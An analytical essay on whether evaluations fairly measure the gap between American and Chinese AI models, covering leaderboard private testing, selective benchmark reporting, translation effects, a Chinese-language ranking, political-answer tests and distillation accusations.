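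LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 100 points for ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a result much closer to LMArena's estimate. With 3,000 votes, a version's rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high.

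The excess also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a version gained 20 points by luck from 1,200 votes, the excess falls to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and to 2 points after 10,800 new votes. By late November 2026, Arena had collected about 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Each vote compares two models, so that is roughly 43,000 votes per model. This luck therefore matters mostly in the first days after a release, when newspapers report the ranking.

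Real versions differ in quality too. If their true ratings also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 would appear about 28 points above the average, and half of that would be a real advantage with voters. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best version is good. This seems fair, but the version voters like best may not be the most capable one.

### How much could this change the gap?

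In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the top American laboratories had Arena ratings of 1,503 (Anthropic), 1,495 (xAI), 1,494 (Google) and 1,481 (OpenAI). The best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, while Alibaba had 1,449 and DeepSeek had 1,424.

An excess of 20 points would have been enough to lift OpenAI from fourth place to second, and is about half of the 39-point gap between the best American and Chinese models. If only the American rating had been 20 points too high, the true gap would have been 19 points, with the American model winning 53% of votes, whereas the same error in only the Chinese rating would have made it 59 points, or 58% of votes. If both ratings had been 20 points too high, the errors would have cancelled.

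Private testing can't explain the long-term change. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). A model rated 300 points above another wins about 85% of the votes between them. Chinese models have become much better at pleasing Arena's visitors, but the last 20 points of the gap are not a sound basis for an argument.

The gap hasn't closed since March, either. In the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the top 15 models were all American. The fifteenth had 1,493 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1,481, so the best Chinese model was between 34 and 46 points behind Gemini.

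### Llama 4 and the taste of voters

Meta's private testing came just before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. A version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental did well on the leaderboard, but Meta published the weights of a different version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena called the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to inspect and promised to update its rules.

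Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview quoted by Willison that the released version ranked lower because it didn't have this tuning. In November 2026 it ranked 260th, 85 places below DeepSeek's R1, an older model.

Many voters can't check a long technical answer, so they may reward a confident tone, neat formatting or extra length. A model tuned to those tastes keeps winning votes for as long as the tastes last. Extra votes don't remove this advantage, which makes it a more serious problem than luck. The questions also cover some subjects more than others. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

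The November ranking suggests that voters now have trouble telling strong models apart. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502 points and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months earlier, had 1,503. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although Artificial Analysis ranked one above every Chinese model that month. Arena says its text ranking measures which model is best at "everyday chat", so a small gap may only mean that most everyday questions are now easy for all these models.

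An operator can correct for some voter biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two that appeared in May in votes from a new kind of comparison. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. For each bias, Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry calculation that estimates the bias and removes it from the ratings. The same method works for other features, such as length or formatting, but only if someone has thought to measure them.

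### Training on the leaderboard's own questions

Arena sends visitors' requests to the developers whose models answer them, so developers can train on those requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its comparisons and that Singh and colleagues had left out models like Llama. The researchers' own total is close to LMArena's. They count open-weight models (29.7%) separately from fully open-source ones (8.9%), and together the two groups make up 38.6%.

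Old requests are useful because visitors repeat them, with about 7% of the requests from December 2024 appearing word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training examples (0%, 30% or 70%). They tested each copy against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the leaderboard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

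| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate of Cohere's small model on ArenaHard more than doubled, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. This is good evidence that a model can get better at Arena's kind of request without becoming more knowledgeable. LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the real ranking would change by as much. A large developer that already trains on many similar conversations would also probably gain less than Cohere's model.

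The researchers also found that a single Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small start-up. Without announcing it, Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, and open models were somewhat more likely to be among them. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so these differences probably helped the American side, if they affected the national comparison at all.

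### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private result, limit the number of private versions (they suggested three at a time), retire open and closed models at equal rates, show models more evenly, and list every model it retires. Arena now lists every model it retires. It also says it normally shows public models equally often, with some adjustments, and reweights votes so that uneven exposure doesn't bias the ratings.

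Arena has not adopted the first two. It still lets developers test multiple private versions, with no stated limit, and shows the results only to the developer. It deals with lucky ratings by marking a model's rating as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. In 2025, LMArena promised to do this only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once.

The rules are stricter about the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a ranking before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the rules, let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the visitor's request, but the current version does not include that permission. Arena still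 gives developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models, so the training advantage remains.

### Moonshot's 35 benchmarks

Developers have even more freedom when they publish their own test results. If a developer compares its model with an equally good rival on 70 tests, its model will win about 35, and the developer can publish only those 35. A count of wins therefore means little unless readers know how the developer chose the tests.

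scaling01 sorted the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with Kimi K3 into 12 vision tests, 12 agent tests, 8 coding tests and 3 tests of reasoning and knowledge, so vision and agent tasks made up 24 of the 35. Besides cyber security, the list left out tests of biology, chemistry and pure reasoning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, later gave a longer list of 45. The table shows how often Kimi K3 scored higher than each American model, leaving out tests in the longer list where the American model has no score.

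| Opponent | Launch list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 of 35 | 43 of 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 35 | 30 of 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 of 35 | 15 of 41 |

The two columns may not match exactly, because scaling01 seems to have counted some tests twice, once with tools and once without. Still, Kimi K3 went from winning about half of its comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol to two-thirds, and the main change was that Moonshot had added more agent tests.

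On the launch list, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 in 30 of 35 comparisons, far more than luck would give two equal models, so it was probably better at the kinds of agent, vision and coding work listed. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 of 35, which is close to half, so the list gives no reason to rank either model above the other. scaling01 concluded that Kimi K3's coding was comparable to that of the best American models, but that the list could not show Kimi K3 was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

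Counting wins also ignores their size. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on one spreadsheet test by 34.8 to 34.7. It won 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, but Moonshot disclosed that Fable 5 had hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

Many of Kimi K3's coding scores come from Moonshot's own scaffold, Kimi Code, which could have given the model an unfair advantage. Where Moonshot also gives results from a second scaffold, the scores are nearly the same, such as 67.5 and 67.3 on DeepSWE. The Decoder reported that independent testing by Artificial Analysis largely confirmed Moonshot's results.

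Moonshot AI was also modest about its model. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranked the model's overall performance behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience". Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot claimed Kimi K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the announcement, those words describe only a four-task experiment in which models had to speed up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Fortune's readers would have thought Moonshot was claiming much more than it was.

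### Do Chinese laboratories train for the tests?

Critics often accuse Chinese laboratories of "benchmaxxing", which means focusing a model's training on tests so that it scores better than it performs in real work. The accusation came up again in August 2026, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai had started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only extended the later stages of training, yet the new model outscored Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with about a third as many parameters.

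Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, answered the accusation in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). Lambert thinks Z.ai probably does care "slightly more" about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic, because ranking high on an index like Artificial Analysis's affects Z.ai's share price and helps it raise money. But Lambert says mild benchmaxxing is normal across the industry, and many companies buy training data aimed at the benchmarks where they are behind. On this view, GLM-5.3's published scores are real, though the model is probably narrower than the best American ones.

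This position seems reasonable, but it rests more on Lambert's knowledge of the industry than on measurements. Lambert wrote the piece before Z.ai had published the weights and had not yet tested the model properly. The difference between scores on public and private tests is better evidence for the accusation, and a small American model, GPT-5.4 mini, showed the same pattern as DeepSeek V4.

American developers also do poorly by this standard. Besides Llama 4, Reiter (2025) discusses OpenAI's o1 results on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test. The researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran the test independently and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter says OpenAI had altered the benchmark in a way that might be defensible but made its score useless for comparison with other systems, and calls this gaming. Lambert adds that Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have mixed reputations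 among users despite excellent scores.

Someone who discounts GLM-5.3's results because Z.ai wanted a high score should discount American results for the same reason. One country's results might still deserve a larger discount, but SPAR compared developers' scores with independent ones and found no significant difference between the two countries.

Lambert thinks the timing of releases matters more than any of this. Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often spend months testing first. Chinese laboratories can use those months to keep improving their scores, so their newest models are compared with American models that are several months old. If Lambert is right, public rankings would make the gap look smaller than it is even if nobody trained for the tests.

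## Does it matter whether the test is in Chinese or English?

Most of the tests behind the estimates above are in English. A Chinese scientist could suspect that this favours American models, and an American could make the opposite complaint about SuperCLUE, which is in Chinese. Both complaints tend to mix up three things: the language of the question, the cultural knowledge needed to answer it, and the politics of the answer the evaluator counts as correct.

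Translating a geometry problem doesn't change its answer. A request for three poems about the winter solstice requires knowledge of Chinese literature, even after translation into English. A question about the status of Taiwan is difficult because the American and Chinese governments would mark the answers differently.

Better translation helps only with the language, and evaluators still have to decide whether to measure cultural knowledge. A benchmark can also be in Chinese without testing Chinese culture, for example if it consists of programming and mathematics. SuperCLUE's current ranking largely fits that description.

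### Equal ability, unequal scores

Psychometricians, who study the design of tests, say that a test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of success on every question, whichever group they belong to. A question that is harder for one group than for another of equal ability shows differential item functioning (DIF). The definition specifies equal ability because groups can score differently on a fair test. If American models solve more programming tasks than Chinese ones, they may just be better at programming.

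DIF adds a term to the item response formula, in which θ is ability and δ is difficulty:

P(correct) = σ(θ − δ − b)

Here b is the extra difficulty for one group, and is zero for the other.

Suppose an American and a Chinese model have equal ability, and each has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. If a clumsy translation makes the question harder for the American model alone, with b = 0.3, that model's chance falls to 1 / (1 + e^0.3), or about 43%.

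On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of a correct answer by ten, so a shift of 0.3 in log-odds equals 0.3 × 400 / ln 10, or about 52 points. The American frontier gained roughly that much every four weeks in the months before DeepSeek V4. A model loses the full 52 points only if every question becomes harder for it by the same amount. If only one question in five does, it loses about 10 points.

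A bias that affects every question equally is also the hardest to find. If a model has ability θ and the bias makes every question 0.3 harder for it, it gives the same pattern of answers as an unbiased model of ability θ − 0.3, so no analysis of the answers can tell the two apart. Statisticians can find bias that affects some questions more than others by comparing test-takers with the same total score on one question at a time. If pupils with 30 marks out of 50 do equally well on most questions in both languages, but 60% of the English group and 40% of the Chinese group solve question 12, the translation of that question is worth checking.

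International school tests do this routinely. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in about 80 countries, checks its translations in roughly these steps:

1. The organisers prepare the questions in English and French.
2. In each country, two translators work separately, and a third person combines their versions.
3. An independent verifier compares the result with the originals.
4. Pupils try out the questions in a field trial, usually a year before the main test.
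5. After the main test, statisticians check whether each question was about as hard in each country and language as pupils' overall ability predicts. If it wasn't, they can give it a separate difficulty for that group or leave it out of that group's results.

PISA tests thousands of pupils in each country, so it can estimate how hard each question is for each group. AI evaluators have perhaps a dozen frontier models from each country, many of them closely related, which is too few to do the same. But a model, unlike a pupil, can take both versions of a test without remembering the first. An evaluator who asked a model one question about 700 times in each language would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% correct answers in one language and 43% in the other.

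As with contamination, translation changes the gap between the countries only if it costs one side more than the other.

### What translation does to scores

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests models on 100 short puzzles that people find easy. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model must say whether to walk or sail there. Models often recommend walking, which leaves the boat behind. Tang translated all the questions into Chinese, adapting cultural references where necessary, and gave both versions to four of Anthropic's Claude models and four of OpenAI's GPT models. An AI judge marked the answers.

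| Model | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 66.6% | 64.0% | −2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 83.3% | +6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Think | 74.0% | 65.7% | −8.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 32.3% | −7.3 |

The average fall is small, but individual models' scores can change a lot. Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 Think by about 3 points in English and 18 in Chinese. On the logistic scale, Opus gained almost 0.4 in Chinese and GPT-5.4 Think lost about 0.4, so a shift of 0.3 is quite realistic for a single model.

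Tang suggests that Chinese phrasing may have disrupted shortcuts that Opus 4.6 had learned in English. Luck is a simpler explanation. A gain of 6 points could mean that the model did better on ten puzzles and worse on four, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Repeated runs don't remove this uncertainty, because there are still only 100 puzzles. The number of runs is also unclear. Tang describes ten per puzzle but counts 300 responses per model, which implies three, and the published percentages fit three better.

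BrainBench included no Chinese models, so it can't show whether translation changes the gap between the two countries' models. But it gives a reason not to assume that all American models' scores drop by a similar amount when the test is in Chinese.

Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested models from both countries on longer tasks in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*. They started from an English benchmark in which a model acts as an assistant on a simulated phone, searching emails, changing calendar entries and sending messages. They translated it into ten languages, including Mandarin, Japanese, Indonesian and Turkish. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

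A task like this is harder to translate than a puzzle because it may become impossible if the request uses one version of a colleague's name and the address book uses another. The researchers had an AI model translate the contents of the phone, built a table of recurring names and terms, and then used that table to translate the requests and expected answers. They also rewrote the AI judge's instructions, which had contained only English examples. On the answers that needed the judge, it agreed with human markers as well in Mandarin as in English (0.971, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less well in Turkish (0.886).

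Every model did worse outside English. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8.8 points on average and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 9.1, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, lost 18.4. Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini in English but fell behind it in the other languages, so it must have lost more too. On this evidence, testing only in English would help open-weight Chinese models against the leading closed American ones, compared with testing in several languages, whereas the usual Chinese complaint is that it hurts them.

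But the averages cover ten languages, and Chinese models may do much better in Chinese than in Turkish. Kimi also ran in a different scaffold from the other models, because it scored almost zero in theirs. This makes its scores harder to compare with Gemini's, but it shouldn't much affect how far Kimi's score drops when the test is translated, since Kimi used the same scaffold in every language.

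Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the total loss to the models, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the marking. If those shares held for Claude, translation would account for about 3 of its 9 lost points. The 55% is debatable because it includes some mistakes that a human assistant might also make. The linguists who read the transcripts found that models sometimes acted on too many items in Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, which often don't distinguish singular from plural. "Cancel the meeting" and "cancel the meetings" can be the same sentence in Chinese. A Chinese author would probably have added a number or a date, which is a good reason to write some questions in Chinese from the start.

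CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking contain another hint that performance across languages doesn't depend only on a model's nationality. CAISI used MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test in English, and MMMLU, a translated version of an older test from the same family. Kimi was only half a point behind GPT-5 on the English test (89.3% against 89.8%) but 4.5 points behind on the translated one (83.2% against 87.7%). Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% and 83.8%, a pattern much closer to Kimi's than to GPT-5's. The two tests use different questions, so language can't explain all of the difference.

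Different models sometimes lead in Chinese and in English. HKU Business School's *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*, which compared older models, ranked Baidu's Ernie Bot 4 first in Chinese and GPT-4 Turbo first in English. The school used the same framework for both languages but tested 14 models in Chinese and 16 in English. The tasks included writing, role-playing and safety as well as reasoning, so Ernie's lead may have come from style or local knowledge as much as from understanding the language.

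### Knowing about China

In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six Chinese and four American models 629 questions in Chinese on traditional culture, including history, poetry, opera and famous people. They turned off web search and extended reasoning. Two researchers marked the short answers separately, and a third decided when they disagreed.

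| Type of question | Number | Average Chinese lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 456 | 6.5 |
| Fill in the blank | 144 | 10.7 |
| Short answer | 29 | 16.4 |

The Chinese models led by about 8 points when scores were weighted by the number of questions. Kimi K2 answered every multiple-choice and fill-in question correctly. GPT-5.1 got 90% of the multiple-choice questions right but only six of the 29 short answers. When asked for winter solstice poems, it gave Liu Zongyuan's "River Snow", which is about winter but not the solstice.

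The size of the lead is uncertain. The questions came from a 2018 competition at a Chinese college and were available on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, so models from either country could have trained on them. Chinese developers may well collect more Chinese web pages, which would give their models more knowledge of the culture but also more chances to memorize these questions. Scores on the short-answer questions also depended on the markers' taste. The markers rejected Claude Sonnet 4.5's account of the imperial calendar because it was too brief, although the model had received no instruction about length.

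Still, a Chinese lead on this subject is plausible, and it doesn't seem to come from the language alone. Liu and colleagues cite SuperCLUE's general ranking from November 2025, also in Chinese, which had GPT-5.1 first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second and DeepSeek-V3.2 third. Yet GPT-5.1 had the lowest scores of the ten models on two of the three types of culture question, so a poor result on winter poems is weak evidence that a model can't reason in Chinese.

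Whether questions about Chinese culture belong in a comparison of frontier models depends on the comparison's purpose. They should matter a great deal to a school in Xi'an choosing an AI literature tutor, but very little to someone estimating how soon China could match an American model's ability to do research. If evaluators include Chinese culture in a general score, they would need a reason to leave out American culture, and if they include both, the weights they choose could decide which model scores higher.

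### A Chinese evaluator's ranking

Researchers from Westlake University in Hangzhou and CLUE, the group that produces the SuperCLUE ranking, created its first version. In *SuperCLUE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) combined multiple-choice and open questions in Chinese and used GPT-4 to judge the open answers. An American model therefore helped mark a Chinese test, which may have favoured models that wrote like GPT-4.

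On its GitHub page, under the name CLUE benchmark, the group behind SuperCLUE describes it as a benchmark for foundation models in Chinese. The group also lists a separate test of agents, built on tasks originally written in Chinese rather than translated. In *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, Ding describes the people behind SuperCLUE as university researchers, many of them from Westlake. That makes SuperCLUE's results more independent than those from a developer or a government ministry, though the researchers could still have commercial ties to the companies they rank.

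The November 2026 ranking covered 19 models and five kinds of task: programming as an agent, mathematical reasoning, very long texts, following precise instructions, and avoiding made-up answers. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* reported these scores:

| Model | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | US | 73.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | US | 71.76 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 61.46 |
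| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 58.95 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 50.66 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | China | 42.06 |

SuperCLUE treats models within one point of each other as tied, and the top-scoring Chinese model was 12 points behind the top-scoring American one. Gemini scored 83.19 for avoiding made-up answers and Kimi scored 67.78, although HK01 described this as a strength of Kimi's among Chinese models. Gemini 4 Argon may not have been the strongest American model that month, since Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's November ranking.

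American models also led a mid-2026 SuperCLUE ranking of 21 models on 492 questions, taking the first four places, according to HK01's *最新AI評測出爐*. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro were close together around fifth. The gap was much smaller on some tasks, such as writing code, where Qwen3.7-Max was less than 2 points behind the leading foreign models.

A Chinese group chose SuperCLUE's tasks, asked the questions in Chinese and still ranked American models first, so English questions or an American agency's agenda are unlikely to explain the results. For a Chinese scientist who distrusts CAISI, SuperCLUE is probably better evidence of how the models rank than anything CAISI could publish.

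The ranking is less useful for measuring the size of the gap. The 12 points are on SuperCLUE's own scale, and the report doesn't convert them into months. The five tasks also resemble those in American indexes, so SuperCLUE could miss the same abilities those indexes miss. An outsider would need the questions and marking rules, as well as the published scores, to repeat the test.

SuperCLUE's choice of tasks seems to have changed a lot. In April 2024 it used more than 2,100 questions on language understanding, general knowledge, creative writing, role-playing, logic and programming. The Chinese company SenseTime announced that its SenseChat V5 had scored 80.03, ahead of a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 79.13. The Taiwanese article *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好* pointed out that SenseChat was far behind GPT-4 in programming. Under the rule used in November 2026, the overall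 result would have been a tie. A test with more writing and general knowledge might still favour Chinese models more than today's version does.

Other, more recent tests in Chinese have put a Chinese model first. In 2025 HKU Business School tested 36 models on reasoning in Chinese, using questions that were 90% original or heavily rewritten. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro came first with 93 points, just ahead of GPT-5 in the mode that automatically adjusts how long it reasons. Later that year, the school tested 37 models available by mid-September and found the American models ahead overall in advanced reasoning. Both tests were in Chinese, so the language can't explain why a Chinese model led in one and American models led in the other. The choice of questions and models is a more likely reason.

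### Answers the two governments dispute

CAISI has also tested whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. For each question, it checks the model's answer against a list of the party's talking points, then scores the model by the average percentage it agrees with. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. NIST had earlier announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as American models did.

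CAISI keeps these results apart from its capability scores. It put them in a separate chart for Kimi K2 Thinking, and its report on GLM-5.2 has no section on party narratives. The five subject areas behind its eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 don't include politics, so a Chinese critic can't dismiss that estimate as a penalty for political answers.

Including political answers in a capability score would make the score hard to interpret. If CAISI added them as a sixth area of equal weight and gave each model 100 minus its agreement score, Kimi K2 Thinking would get 93 in English and 74 in Chinese. Asking the political questions in Chinese instead of English would lower its overall average by about 3 points, even though its mathematics and programming had not changed. The model may also know an answer that its developer has trained it not to give, in which case the political score would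 reflect its behaviour more than its ability.

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a scientist at a state-funded Chinese institute would find it very hard to approve an answer key that marks the government's position wrong. American scientists would have the same difficulty with a Chinese test that counted how often American models repeat the US government's positions.

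The case for including political answers is that they affect what a model is good for. A historian who asks about the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989 needs an accurate answer, so a model that avoids the subject is less useful for research. Kimi's scores suggest that people who ask in Chinese get different information from people who ask in English, which neither group would easily notice. NIST treats censorship as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. If scientists left political questions out of a joint test without saying so, readers could assume that a high-scoring model is reliable on everything.

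The political results seem to belong in a separate report, with a clear note in the capability results that they leave politics out. Scientists from both countries might still agree on some counts that don't require them to agree about Taiwan, such as how often a model refuses a question or how often its Chinese and English answers contradict each other. But a model that repeated the official line in every language would look consistent, so an American evaluator who cares about accuracy would still want to publish a test like CAISI's.

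## If a Chinese model was trained on American outputs, does its score still count?

An American who accepts that a Chinese model did well on a fair test may still object that it learned its skills from American models. In 2026, US companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of collecting millions of answers from models such as Claude and GPT and training their own models on them, a technique known as distillation. The Chinese government replied that companies everywhere use the technique and that China's progress is its own.

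### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The usual steps are:

1. The developer collects requests that exercise a skill, such as repairing faulty programs.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally showing its reasoning.
3. The developer removes answers that are wrong or unclear.
4. Training adjusts the student's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the teacher's answers, word by word.

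The term "distillation" comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which the student model learned to match the teacher model's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a 70% chance of being the next word and "dog" 25%. The student learns from those numbers that "dog" was also a reasonable choice, which it wouldn't learn from finished text containing only "cat". American companies don't provide the probabilities this requires through their APIs. As Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the word now usually means training on text written by a stronger model.

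A model can still learn a lot from another model's text alone. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

The teacher was DeepSeek's own model, so this was an ordinary use of the technique. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes other legitimate uses. Black Forest Labs distilled its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions, OpenAI offers business customers tools for training custom models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3.

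A developer can also use a stronger model as a grader. In this form of reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, the stronger model scores them against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike a student trained to copy the stronger model's answers, this student may find solutions the stronger model would not have produced, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. But it can't learn to prefer good answers that the stronger model scores poorly.

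### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai developer MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic also explained why it blamed these companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fit its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

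Other American companies made similar accusations that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had collected outputs from OpenAI's models, and Google documented attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini.

In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) gives a count of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives a much higher figure for Alibaba and new figures for four other companies.

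| Company | February disclosure | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million. The two figures for Alibaba cover different periods, so both could be right. Anthropic reported nearly 3 million exchanges on the busiest days, and about six weeks at that rate would account for the difference.

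Anthropic reported that the companies used Claude as a grader as well as a source of examples. Z.ai had Claude judge model outputs, filter training data and write new tasks. Alibaba used it to help build practice environments for its models' reinforcement learning.

The US government has also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (Gokce, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*, 2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and thought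 the Chinese government probably knew about it.

### The Chinese replies

A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day, calling the accusation groundless and without legal basis, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that helps developing countries share in the benefits of AI. It accused the United States of using security agencies to protect private companies and called the geographical restrictions in American user agreements unfair.

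The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, because American companies train on Chinese models. For example, Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. An American could answer that Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic refuses to serve China at all. But the ministry objects to that refusal too, so much of the dispute is about who may use a model and on what terms.

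Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning instead attributed China's progress to "self-reliance and strength in science and technology", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The state-run Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the American agencies had published no evidence. It also quoted Liu Wei, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who criticised Washington for turning commercial competition into a national security matter.

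The companies said much less. Moonshot declined to comment. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story Broadband Breakfast ran as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories reject the idea that distillation explains their progress.

Some American companies also defend distillation. In a July letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, Nvidia urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies chose to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

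### What an outsider can check

The strongest evidence is in the American companies' records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic's February post gave totals, a summary of how it identified each company and one approximate example of a request. Similar accusations from OpenAI and Google make Anthropic's more believable, but all three compete with the companies they accuse.

Dates are easier to check, and those in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI dates GPT-5 to 7 August that year. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, but then their dates for the distillation are wrong. This looks more like careless drafting than invention, but it won't help persuade sceptics in Beijing.

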